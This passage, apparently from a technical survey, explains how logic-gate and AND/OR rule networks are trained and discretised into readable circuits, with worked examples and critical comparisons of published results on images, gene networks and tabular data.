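A network can still contain redundant gates. If gates A and B both copy X and the output is A OR B, a search for subcircuits will find one that uses A and another that uses B. The diagram shows why there are two, but there is still no single answer to which gate is responsible for the output. A program can simplify the formula to X, though the result no longer describes the gates in the network.

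The function still has as many formulas as before, and negation alone accounts for many of them. When all 16 two-input gates are available, one can replace any gate before the output with its opposite, then replace the gates it feeds with ones that invert that input. The size, wiring and truth table stay the same. A circuit with ten gates before its output gate therefore has 2^10 = 1,024 versions that differ only in this way. All of them fit the training data equally well, so a second training run may well produce a different circuit.

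Checking whether two training runs learned the same function requires a representation that does not depend on the circuit. A truth table works for a few inputs. For more inputs, an ordered binary decision diagram can work, because each function has exactly one such diagram once the input order is fixed and all possible merges are made. Neither representation records which gates the network used.

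## Networks in which every unit is a logic gate

A network made only of the 16 two-input logic gates avoids the cut-offs and competing interpretations that complicate reading an MLP, and a person or a program can check it gate by gate.

Networks of logic gates are hard to train. Gradient descent works by small changes, and no small change turns AND into OR. Trying every combination is also impractical, because even ten two-input gates with fixed wiring allow 16^10 choices, about a trillion.

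*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to train such networks by gradient descent. The researchers wanted speed more than readable logic, and their circuits classified over a million small images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. The trained networks' logic is also explicit, and most later work on trainable gates builds on this method.

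### Making a gate trainable

Petersen and colleagues replace each gate with a smooth version that accepts any values from 0 to 1. If its inputs a and b are the probabilities that two independent bits are 1, the smooth gate returns the probability that the real gate would output 1. A smooth version of a discrete function is called a relaxation.

| Gate | Smooth version | Value at a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
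|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |
| NOT a | 1 − a | 0.10 |

When a and b are bits, each formula gives exactly the gate's output. For values between 0 and 1, the formulas rely on the assumption that the inputs are independent, which fails when two wires trace back to the same unit. For example, the XOR of a bit with itself is always 0, but the formula gives 0.5 when both inputs are 0.5.

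Each unit reads two wires from the previous layer, which are chosen at random before training and never changed. The unit also has 16 weights, one per gate. A function called softmax turns the weights into positive shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each weight and dividing each result by the total of the results. During training, the unit outputs the average of all 16 smooth gates, weighted by their shares, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share.

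A Boolean function needs only one output unit. To classify images, Petersen and colleagues give each class a group of output units and choose the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

### One unit before and after the choice

Suppose training leaves a unit with a share of 0.7 for AND, 0.2 for OR and 0.1 for XOR. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, it outputs 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.726. For the binary inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Choosing AND alone changes these outputs to 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the same as rounding each to the nearest bit.

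The choice can also be wrong. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit with shares of 0.4 for "copy a", 0.3 for "copy b" and 0.3 for OR. The table shows both units.

| a, b | First unit, mixture | First unit, chosen gate (AND) | Second unit, mixture | Second unit, chosen gate (copy a) | OR, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
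| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second unit behaves most like OR, but the rule picks "copy a" because that gate has the largest single share. On the input (0, 1), the unit's output falls from 0.6 to 0.

The discretisation gap is the accuracy of the relaxed network minus the accuracy of the circuit obtained by fixing each unit to one gate. If the inputs are bits, the whole gap comes from choosing gates, because a smooth gate gives the same output on bits as the Boolean gate it stands for. Petersen and colleagues reported a gap below 0.1% on handwritten digits and observed that most units had converged to a single gate. The gap can be much larger in deeper networks and on harder tasks.

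### Confident units can still be wrong together

*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that a gap can remain between a relaxed network and its discretized version, even when the relaxed network is optimal and every unit gives nearly all of its weight to one gate.

The proof uses a network that outputs the sum of 1,000 units, each with a share of 99% for the constant gate FALSE and 1% for the constant gate TRUE. The relaxed sum is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so if the right answer is 10, the relaxed network is perfect. Choosing the most likely gate turns every unit into FALSE, and the sum drops to 0. With 10,000 units at 99.9%, each unit is closer to a single gate, but the error is still 10. A circuit with exactly ten units set to TRUE would output the right answer, but a unit's own shares don't determine whether it should be one of the ten.

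This construction works only if the output sums many units, as it does in the image classifiers. A network with a single output gate is less vulnerable, but one still has to judge each unit's confidence relative to the number of units.

Gerlach also measured the effect in trained networks by fixing one unit at a time to its most likely gate and recording the change in the network's loss. The correlation between a unit's uncertainty about its gate and the change in loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.45, depending on the layer and the network. An estimate based on the gradient of the loss correlated much better with the change, at 0.58 to 0.99. However, choosing gates by that estimate instead of by their shares often made the loss worse. The estimate is reliable only for small changes in a unit's output, and the gate with the best estimate tends to make a large change.

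### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Rüttgers and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the 16 weights. A unit that is half "copy a" and half "copy b" outputs 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the four rows of the truth table, and so does a unit that is half AND and half OR. The two mixtures are the same function at every point, so the weights cannot reliably show which gate a unit resembles.

Their alternative has one weight per row of the gate's truth table. A unit outputs

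(1 − a)(1 − b)·w00 + (1 − a)b·w01 + a(1 − b)·w10 + ab·w11,

where each w lies between 0 and 1. After training, each w is rounded to the nearer bit, and the four bits are the gate's truth table. The problem unit above has w values of 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which round to OR. For any single unit, this rounding gives the closest possible gate.

The 16 weights also slow down training. Every gate has its opposite among the 16, and the two have opposing effects on the output. If all the gates have equal weight, these effects cancel completely and the unit outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs. With random starting weights they cancel in part, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Rüttgers and colleagues found that across 40 layers the gradient shrank to about 10^−34, too small for the early layers to learn from.

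The four-weight form alone improved this only to about 10^−16. The rest of the fix comes from a 2024 paper by Petersen and others, in which every unit starts as a near-copy of one of its inputs. In the 16-weight form, a starting weight of 5 for the copying gate and 0 for the others gives that gate a share of 91%. A change in the copied input then changes the output by about 90% as much, so a signal can survive many layers.

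Rüttgers and colleagues tested the new four-weight form on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In a network 20 times as deep as the original design, the 16-weight form needed 222,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, and the four-weight form passed that level within 26,000. In a convolutional version at five times the original depth, the four-weight circuit was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the 16-weight one. The two had differed by only a few percent before discretisation, so most of the 16-weight network's shortfall came from the final choice of gates. Extra depth brought little benefit even with four weights. They suspect that the random wiring and the coarse conversion of pixels into bits limited the benefit.

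*WARP Logic Neural Networks* (Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) also uses four numbers per two-input gate but writes the gate differently. It codes each bit as −1 or +1. If the coded inputs are u and v, every two-input gate is the sign of a weighted sum of 1, u, v and uv. For example, AND is the sign of −1 + u + v + uv, and XOR is the sign of −uv. During training, a smooth S-shaped function replaces the sign, and the four weights can be any real numbers.

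Both forms make larger gates practical. A unit cannot hold a weight for each of the 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) possible six-input gates, but it can hold one for each of the 64 rows of a truth table.

On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, WARP's circuits were more accurate than those of the earlier four-weight form. The comparison is loose because Gerlach and colleagues took approximate figures for the earlier form from its paper instead of rerunning it. They also found that WARP's gap grew during training, especially for gates with more inputs. Finding the closest gate for each unit therefore does not close the gap for a whole network, because many small changes can add up.

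### Training with definite gates

A more direct remedy is to use definite gates during training. In the straight-through method, each unit computes its output with its most likely gate, but the gradient calculation treats the unit as if it still used the mixture. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* points out that the network in training is therefore already the final circuit, so no gap can appear afterwards.

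That paper (2026) also uses the straight-through method to select each unit's inputs, as does *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026).

*Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) combined the straight-through method with random noise in the choice of gate. This cut the discretization gap by 98%, made training 4.5 times faster, and left no gates unused, whereas almost half had been unused before.

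A gap of zero means only that the trained model and the circuit are the same, so even a circuit that outputs 0 on every input can have no gap. A drawback of the method is that the gradient comes from a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. In the WARP experiments, plain smooth training reached the highest accuracy before discretisation, while the straight-through versions had no gap.

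Gerlach tried starting training with mixtures of gates and switching every unit to its most likely gate partway through. Compared with choosing gates only at the end, this raised the final circuits' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 66.4%, from 67.7% to 69.3% and from 59.3% to 60.5% for three networks. A more careful schedule, which fixed each unit's gate when this was expected to help based on the gradient, was not consistently better. Gerlach concludes that switching early helps mainly because the network can adapt to definite gates while it is still learning.

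### Learning the wiring

Random wiring is a disadvantage when only some inputs matter. If a function of ten bits is just x1 XOR x2, a randomly wired gate in the first layer has a 1 in 45 chance of reading that pair. Gates in later layers can still combine the two bits, but only if the random wiring brings both to the same gate.

Giving every gate a weight for every possible wire solves this but takes a lot of memory. Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, instead keep a shortlist of eight candidate wires for each gate input. The gate uses the candidate with the largest weight. Every 20 training steps, the program replaces the four weakest candidates with new ones, chosen either at random or using the gradient. For a layer of 12,000 gates, the shortlists take about 1.5 megabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for a full set of weights.

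They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three layers of gates, learning only the wires into the first layer. They trained each run for two hours.

| Wiring of the first layer | Accuracy, 12,000 gates per layer | Accuracy, 24,000 gates per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Fixed shortlist of eight | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Refreshed shortlist, random | 55.9% | 56.6% |
| Refreshed shortlist, guided by the gradient | 56.1% | 57.5% |

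Learning the wires added about six percentage points, whereas doubling the number of randomly wired gates added 1.5. Refreshing the shortlist accounts for most of the gain. A full set of weights did no better than the shortlists, reaching 55.9% with 12,000 gates per layer, and would not fit in memory with 24,000.

When Kresse and colleagues also let training choose the wires into the third layer of their larger networks, accuracy on the training images kept rising but accuracy on new images fell. Fixed wiring limits what a network can learn, and this seems to give some protection against overfitting.

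### The Stochastic Boolean Circuit

Image accuracy is an indirect test of whether gates can learn logic. Li and colleagues worked on Boolean functions themselves. The trainable circuit that they compared with MLPs is their Stochastic Boolean Circuit, whose weights define probabilities for drawing a circuit at random:

1. Each slot in the first layer draws one input bit or its negation.
2. Each later unit draws two wires from the layer before. The formula for the second wire makes it less likely to repeat the first.
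3. Each unit draws one of the 16 gates.

Their first main theorem is that a draw gives a valid circuit with probability 1, whatever the weights. This follows almost directly from the design, since only bits, wires and gates can be drawn. Because the theorem holds even for untrained weights, it doesn't guarantee that the circuit computes the right function.

The second theorem states that for any Boolean function and any failure probability δ > 0, some network of this kind samples a circuit that is correct on every input with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts from the DNF with one full-length term for each true row of the truth table, splits the large ANDs and ORs into trees of two-input gates, and pads the shorter branches with gates that copy one input. It then makes the weights for the intended wires and gates so large that the model almost always samples them. The padded tree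 for ten inputs has 16,383 gates, however simple the function is.

Juntas need far fewer gates. If only three bits matter, the construction has 32 slots and 31 gates, regardless of the number of irrelevant inputs. Each slot needs one weight for every input bit and another for its negation, so the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

The abstract also claims this linear growth for juntas whose number of relevant bits grows with the logarithm of B, the number of inputs. The corresponding theorem counts gates, not parameters, and gives about B log B gates in the favourable case. The weights for drawing inputs alone then number about B² log B, so the claim about parameters does not follow from the theorem.

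### How large the weights must be

The bound for a single gate shows what "so large" means. Give the intended gate a weight of η and the other 15 a weight of 0. Softmax then draws the intended gate with probability e^η/(e^η + 15), and some other gate with probability 15/(e^η + 15). For the second probability to be at most δ, e^η must be at least 15/δ − 15, or

η ≥ ln(15/δ − 15).

With δ = 0.01, this gives ln(1,485), or about 7.3. A gate with that weight comes out as intended 99% of the time. But if a circuit has 100 such gates and the draws are independent, the probability that all of them come out as intended is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

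Raising η to 11.9 reduces each gate's failure probability to 1 in 10,000 and raises the probability that none of the 100 gates fails to 99%. Larger circuits need larger weights, but η grows only with the logarithm of the number of gates. The draws of wires and input bits also need large weights. Alternatively, one can skip the random draws and choose the most likely gate and wires at each position, as Li and colleagues do when they decode a trained model into a circuit.

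### How well it trains

Like the DNF recipe for MLPs, the theorem does not show that training will find suitable weights. In the experiments, the Stochastic Boolean Circuit got every row right for 97.1% of the functions, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for the MLPs. Its failure rate of 2.9% was more than twice that of the weakest group of MLPs and about 29 times that of the strongest.

Li and colleagues call the benchmark "truth-table completion", but no rows were missing from the training data, so these figures measure only fitting.

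Reaching 97.1% also took a lot of tuning. Li and colleagues ranked settings by exact match on the same benchmark, and they describe no similar search for the MLPs.

| Stage of tuning | Setting | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Best with learned wiring and the input-drawing layer | 75.0% |
| Wiring | Best with wiring hints and no input-drawing layer | 86.5% |
| Smooth gates | Formulas of Petersen and colleagues | 56.9% |
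| Smooth gates | Bump-shaped functions | 84.8% |
| Smooth gates | Gaussian functions | 87.2% |

In a final sweep over network sizes, extra width helped substantially and extra depth tended to hurt. The 97.1% result comes from a model with ten more units per layer than the benchmark's estimate of the width needed.

Before training, a program uses the complete truth table to calculate the wiring hints. It measures how much information each pair of input bits gives about the output and initially favors the most informative pairs. This works for many functions but not for parity of three or more bits, where no pair gives any information. The networks with better results used these hints and also omitted the input-drawing layer that the theorems use, so the two rows for wiring do not show how much each change contributed.

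More surprisingly, the model with smooth gates learned barely more than half of the functions completely when it used the formulas that work well in image classifiers, although it got 95.5% of individual rows right. Under exact match, one wrong row makes the whole function count as a failure, whereas image classifiers can tolerate many faulty gates because they add up votes from large groups of outputs.

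### Whether the trained model is a circuit

Li and colleagues calculated exact match from the trained model's output, counting values above 0.5 as 1, and decoded the model into a circuit afterwards. One summary in the paper mentions choosing the most likely gates at evaluation, but the description of the scoring does not. They report no separate score for the decoded circuits, so the size of the discretisation gap is unknown.

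The perfect score for two-valued units has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues measured this property in the MLPs, but for their own model they infer it from the theorem, which applies to drawn circuits. The Gaussian gates used in training are not exactly two-valued, even when their inputs are bits. Each gate weights all four rows of its truth table by their closeness to the input, so the rows that don't match the input still contribute a little. For example, if the Gaussians had a width of 0.5, a unit that had settled completely on AND would output 0.78 on (1, 1), 0.10 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0.01 on (0, 0).

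A bigger difference is that the proof allows many wires between layers, while the trained version has only two. Each layer has many gates side by side, and each of the two wires carries a weighted average of their outputs. Decoding keeps just one gate per wire.

Decoding can change the function a network computes, as majority of three bits shows. Suppose three gates in the first layer copy x1, x2 and x3, and a wire averages them with shares of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Later layers can pass this average to the output unchanged if their smooth gates copy exactly. The average is above 0.5 exactly when at least two bits are 1, so the relaxed model gets a perfect exact-match score by counting, much as the hidden units of an MLP do. Decoding keeps only the largest share, so the circuit just copies x1, which is wrong on two of the eight rows.

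No other choice of gates would repair the decoded circuit. Each first-layer gate now reads two input bits, and the later gates receive only the outputs of these two gates. To compute majority, the two gates must together read all three bits, so they share one, say x2, and one also reads x1 while the other reads x3. Majority is x1 AND x3 when x2 is 0, and x1 OR x3 when x2 is 1. In both cases, one gate must output x1 or its negation, the other must output x3 or its negation, and the same later gates must combine them. But negating the inputs of AND can't turn it into OR, because the result is still 1 on only one of the four truth-table rows, while OR is 1 on three.

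If the code follows the published description, the decoded circuits cannot compute every Boolean function, and none can depend on more than four input bits. The universality theorem applies to the wider design in the proof. Whether this affects the 97.1% figure depends on the benchmark, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of its functions need more than two wires. They sharpen the shares during training until most are close to 0 or 1, which should make this kind of counting less common. Running each decoded circuit on its full truth table would give the missing score, and would take little computation for functions small enough to train on in full.

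## Networks whose layers are AND and OR rules

Some networks fix each unit's operation in advance as AND or OR, so training only decides which inputs each unit uses. A single unit can then compute an AND of ten literals, which would otherwise take nine two-input gates that training would all have to learn correctly. A weight of 1 includes an input in the rule and a weight of 0 leaves it out, so the table of weights can be read as a list of rules. Researchers have used these networks mainly on tabular data, where each row describes a case, such as a patient, and each column a feature, such as age.

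### Weights that record membership

*Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019) uses the name "membership weights" and points out that one can read the learned function directly from them. During training, weights and inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so each operation needs a smooth formula. For inputs h with weights w, the formulas are

soft AND = ∏(1 − w(1 − h))

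soft OR = 1 − ∏(1 − w·h),

where ∏ means that the factors for all the inputs are multiplied together. In the soft AND, an input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, which changes nothing. An input with weight 1 contributes its own value, so a single false member makes the whole product 0.

Suppose two AND units feed one OR unit, and each variable appears among the inputs both plain and negated. After training and rounding, the AND units have these weights:

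| | x1 | x2 | x3 | NOT x1 | NOT x2 | NOT x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the OR unit has weight 1 on both rules, the network computes (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND NOT x1). A reader can find this formula without a search or a choice of cut-off. On the input (0, 0, 1), rule 1 gives 0 and rule 2 gives 1, so the output is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1.

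### Products that vanish

Multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a very small number. If an AND unit has 100 inputs with the value 0.9 and all its weights are 1, its output is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. The slope of the output with respect to any one weight is even smaller, about 0.000003, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which inputs to drop. The soft OR has the same problem because it also contains a long product.

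In *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) stack alternating layers of these ANDs and ORs. They start every weight between 0 and 0.1. With weights of 0.05 instead of 1, each factor in the example rises from 0.9 to 0.995, and 100 of them multiply to 0.61. They also clip any weight that leaves the range from 0 to 1, instead of using the more common S-shaped function, which flattens out near 0 and 1, where the weights need to end up.

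These steps make the network trainable, but its weights can still settle at values between 0 and 1. For example, in an AND unit with ten weights of 0.4, each false input multiplies the output by 0.6, so the output shrinks as more inputs are false. Rounding sets all ten weights to 0, which leaves an AND with no inputs, and its output is always true.

Across 12 data sets, Wang and colleagues found that extracting rules by rounding sharply lowered the average F1 score, from 84.40 for the trained networks to 47.31 for the rules. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right.

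Their remedy, random binarization, rounds a random subset of the weights, trains the rest for one pass through the data, then restores the rounded weights to their original values and picks a new subset. Rules extracted after this training scored 86.98 on average, higher than the unrounded networks trained without it. They varied the share of rounded weights on one data set, where deep networks did best with 70% to 90% rounded.

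*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which replaces each product v with 1/(1 − ln v). This value is still 1 when v is 1 but approaches 0 much more slowly as v shrinks. In the example with 100 inputs, the output rises from 0.00003 to 0.087, and its slope with respect to one input becomes nearly 300 times as large.

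RRL also replaces random binarization with gradient grafting. At each step, the network runs twice, once with rounded weights and once with unrounded weights. The rounded network's error determines how the output should change, and the unrounded network's slopes determine which weights to adjust. Slopes at the rounded weights would be of little use. If an AND has two false members, for instance, changing either one alone has no effect. The straight-through method relies on such slopes, and it did not converge on any of the three data sets where the researchers tried it.

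Each layer of RRL contains both ANDs and ORs, so the network can also represent an AND of ORs directly, which can be much shorter than the equivalent OR of ANDs (DNF). For example, the rule (a1 OR a2) AND (a3 OR a4) AND ... AND (a19 OR a20) has 20 literals, but its DNF has 1,024 terms of ten literals each.

### When the weights are the formula

Sato and Inoue (2023) present Mat_DNF, a network whose only parameters are two tables, in *Differentiable learning of matricized DNFs and its application to Boolean networks*. One table lists the literals in each term, as in the example above, and the other lists the terms in the formula. When written with ReLU units, the network is the same as the DNF recipe for an MLP, except that training has to find the terms.

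Training minimises a loss, which is the sum of the errors on the data and a penalty for every table entry that is not 0 or 1. The loss is 0 exactly when the tables contain only zeros and ones and the formula is right on every training row. In practice, the program rounds the tables during training and stops when the rounded formula makes no errors.

Sato and Inoue tested Mat_DNF on Boolean networks that model gene regulation. Each gene is on or off, and a Boolean function of the genes' current states determines its next state. Biologists had already written down these functions, so the researchers could check whether Mat_DNF recovered the original formulas.

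| Gene network | Training data | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mammalian cell cycle, 10 genes | all 1,024 states | 9 of 10 |
| Budding yeast cell cycle, 18 genes | 1,000 of 262,144 states | 17 of 18 |
| Myeloid (blood cell) development, 11 genes | 160 states reachable from one start | 6 of 11 |

In the first two networks, the remaining formula was logically equivalent to the original. In the third, the other five formulas each lacked up to three of the original variables. An existing algorithm for gene networks recovered the same six formulas as Mat_DNF. Given complete data for a version of the third network in which all genes update at once, both programs recovered all 11 formulas, but Mat_DNF took 483 seconds and the older algorithm took 1.24 seconds.

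The learned formula is easy to read but may be wrong. Sato and Inoue also trained Mat_DNF on half the rows of random five-variable functions. The formulas fitted all 16 training rows but got an average of 7.5 of the other 16 wrong, hardly better than guessing. Continuing to train after the training error reached zero cut this to 4.2. When Mat_DNF was trained on about a tenth of the rows for one mammalian gene, its formula included four genes that have no influence on that gene. DNF formulas are also poorly suited to parity. Sato and Inoue did not compare Mat_DNF with an MLP.

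Other papers also use gene networks as a test. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) adds NOT operations, and biases that account for unobserved data, to layers of ANDs and ORs. It reports better results than earlier methods at discovering Boolean networks. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (2025) prints the rules one of its models learned. In one rule, a gene switches on when gene 9 is off and at least one of three other conditions holds. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2026) also treats a DNF as a two-layer network, but optimises it with a method designed for variables that must be whole numbers.

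### Deriving rules from weights and a bias

*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer, TELL, with non-negative weights of any size. Each output counts as 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is above 0. Because no weight is negative, switching on another input can never turn an output off, so the rules are the minimal sets of inputs whose weights plus the bias add up to more than 0.

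AIhub's *TELL* (2025), an article by one of the designers, gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The first input alone outweighs the bias, and the other two outweigh it only together, so the rule is x1 OR (x2 AND x3).

This is the same kind of subset search that Towell and Shavlik used on trained networks, but Ragno and colleagues prove that it is exact for one layer with binary inputs. To allow negation, they add a negated copy of each input. A weight of 2 on NOT x is the same as a weight of −2 on x with 2 added to the bias, so each output is still an ordinary threshold unit. One layer therefore cannot compute XOR, and its list of rules can be very long, as it is for "at least 10 of 20 inputs are true". Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that extraction can take exponential time, and prune small weights to reduce the search.

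TELL was compared with several regularised MLPs whose rules come from truth tables after training. The table shows the ReLU version. Fidelity here is an F1 score for agreement between the rules and the network.

| Task | TELL accuracy | ReLU accuracy | TELL fidelity | ReLU fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.28% | 79.06% | 96.15% | 75.30% |
| Indices of democracy | 92.50% | 92.85% | 97.56% | 85.46% |
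| Odd or even digits | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.98% | 93.72% |
| Bird species | 92.39% | 92.43% | 97.99% | 97.45% |

TELL's accuracy is within half a point of the ReLU network's on every task, and its rules are more faithful, though only slightly on the bird task. Ragno and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement between rules and network to tasks with several classes, where TELL's separate outputs do not form a single set of probabilities. They report perfect agreement when they check each output separately.

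### Accuracy on tabular data

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) again uses two-input gates but adapts them to tabular data. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the wires, and the final layer counts the rules that fire for each class. The table compares this design and the two by Wang and colleagues with ordinary MLPs. An average rank of 1 would mean the best result on every data set.

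| Design | Data sets | Measure | Rule network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer logical perceptron, extracted rules | 12 | average F1 | 86.98 | 81.17 |
| RRL | 13 | average rank among 12 models | 2.77 | 5.77 |
| Differentiable logic network | 20 | average rank among 8 models | 2.3 | 4.2 |

These leads are less impressive in detail. The multilayer logical perceptron's entire lead comes from three data sets, two of which have fewer than 200 examples. On the other nine, the ordinary MLP is ahead by an average of 0.1 points. On one of the three, a wine data set, the MLP scored 76.07, while logistic regression, a much simpler model, scored 95.16. An MLP can compute the same function as logistic regression, so this one was probably badly tuned. The RRL paper repeats the MLP scores for the nine data sets that the two papers share.

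RRL's average rank was about the same as those of XGBoost (2.69) and LightGBM (2.77). Both are popular versions of boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and usually do well on tabular data. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper, uses 14 data sets and again finds RRL better than other interpretable models.

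Yue and Jha's networks beat the MLP on 13 of 20 tasks, tied on one and lost on six, as measured by balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. Balanced accuracy averaged 77.9% for their networks and 76.9% for the MLPs, a much smaller gap than you would expect from the ranks. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) extends the design to predicting numbers and tests it on 15 data sets.

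In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues (2024) describe a network that explains each prediction in logically sound text. On 22 data sets, its ROC AUC (the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was higher than an MLP's and statistically similar to those of random forests and boosted trees. Carrow and colleagues also report that its explanations were shorter than those of the methods they compared, and that it had on average less than a hundredth as many parameters.

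On tabular data, a network of rules seems to lose little or no accuracy compared with an MLP. It is harder to say which design is best, because neither Yue and Jha nor Ragno and colleagues tested RRL, though both groups discuss it.

### Turning numbers into bits

Logical rules need binary inputs, so a number such as an age or a bank balance must first be converted into bits such as "age above 36". Each threshold loses information, because this one treats ages 37 and 80 the same. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds for their multilayer logical perceptron before training, and blame them for its poor results on two data sets. RRL instead gives each numeric feature up to 50 random lower bounds and 50 random upper bounds, and the AND and OR units learn which of them to use. The table shows F1 scores on three data sets whose features are all numeric.

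| Data set | MLP | Cuts made before training | RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 100.00 | 94.93 | 100.00 |
| Letters | 92.34 | 84.96 | 96.15 |
| Telescope signals | 83.07 | 80.87 | 86.33 |

RRL differs from the earlier design in other ways, so better cuts may not explain the whole improvement. On two small data sets with no numeric features, RRL did slightly worse on chess and slightly better on tic-tac-toe. That suggests the cuts matter, but accuracy rose by more than five points on connect-4, which also has no numeric features. Extra cuts also give the network more inputs to choose from. With 16 features and 100 bounds each, the first layer has 1,600 input bits.

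Yue and Jha train the cuts that turn numeric features into bits. Each feature gets four or six cuts, which start where a decision tree would put them and then move by gradient descent. A cut that moves outside the feature's range gives the same bit for every case, so it drops out of the rules. When they froze the cuts at their starting positions, the average rank worsened from 2.3 to 3.2 and the networks grew larger.

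Yue and Jha's logic network scored only 69.1% on the letters data, against 94.7% for an MLP. They suggest that rules may not suit this task, since their decision trees also did badly, at 39.7%. This is unlikely, because RRL scored 96.15 on the same data, and a standard decision tree scored 88.20 in the RRL paper. Yue and Jha's trees stored only about 100 numbers each to distinguish 26 letters. Limited size is a more likely explanation for the trees' low score, and perhaps for the logic network's as well.

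TELL learns one threshold for each feature. In a test with artificial data, the correct rule was "x1 above 0.5, and either x2 above 0.2 or x3 above 0.7". The best of 15 runs found the right structure, with thresholds at 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. A single threshold per feature can't express a range, such as an age between 36 and 60. The thresholds also remain slightly soft, so a feature value close to its threshold may not become exactly 0 or 1.

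### Rules that vote

RRL's rules are mostly short. Their average length is below 13 conditions on 11 of the 13 data sets, and as low as 2.11 for wine. On the other two, it is 34.53 for pictures of clothing and 38.28 for Facebook pages. Wang and colleagues conclude that each of the shorter rules is easy to understand, but they did not test this with readers.

RRL's last layer gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that are true, so a single rule does not decide the answer. In a model that predicts which bank customers will open a deposit account, the rule with the largest weight requires a married customer with a balance between −122.5 and 2,606.1, fewer than five contacts in the current campaign, and a successful earlier campaign. The model can still answer "no" for a customer who meets all these conditions if enough rules with negative weights are also true, just as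 one rule with a weight of 1 is outweighed by eleven with weights of −0.1.

Wang and colleagues advise reading the rules with large weights first. They can penalise large weights during training, which leaves fewer rules but may reduce accuracy. In principle, one could turn the vote into a formula by treating the rules as inputs to a threshold unit, but the formula could be too long to read.

Yue and Jha's networks also choose a class by weighted vote. In their diagram for predicting the outcome of cirrhosis, each link to a class has a multiplier, and the class with the highest total is the prediction. The diagram uses ten of the 15 available features.

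The multilayer logical perceptron ends in an OR for each class, so one true rule is enough to select that class without voting. But rules for two classes can be true for the same case, and the program then picks whichever class comes first in its list.

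## Learning the circuit first and compiling it into a network

Most of the gate and rule networks described so far learn by gradient descent, and a program then has to round them into definite logic, often losing some accuracy. Ghoukasian and Kratsios reverse this order with MACCHIATO, an algorithm that infers a Boolean circuit directly from examples and then compiles it into a ReLU network that computes the same function. The compiler records which units make up each gate, so nobody has to interpret the network afterwards.

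The hard part is inferring a circuit from an incomplete truth table. With ten inputs and 1,000 known rows, 24 rows are missing, and there are 2^24 (about 17 million) ways to fill them in. A circuit that fits the known rows may give wrong outputs for the missing ones. *OPTDTALS* (2024) reports that exact synthesis produced very large circuits that overfitted on 100 benchmarks from a 2020 logic synthesis contest, each with 6,400 examples.

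*Boolformer* (2023) trains a transformer to write formulas instead. On longer formulas, its successful answers were often shorter than Espresso's, though only Espresso has to write its answers in DNF. Espresso is a program from the 1980s that chip designers use to simplify truth tables. MACCHIATO relies on it but gives it only small tables.

### Choosing inputs by their influence

The influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output when all the inputs are random bits. For (x1 AND x2) XOR x3, flipping x3 always changes the output, so its influence is 1. Flipping x1 changes the output only when x2 is 1, so x1's influence is 1/2 and, by symmetry, so is x2's. An irrelevant input has an influence of 0.

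MACCHIATO estimates influence from pairs of training examples that differ in one bit. If ten pairs differ only in x1, and three of them have different labels, the estimate for x1 is 0.3. If no pairs differ only in x1, the estimate is 0.

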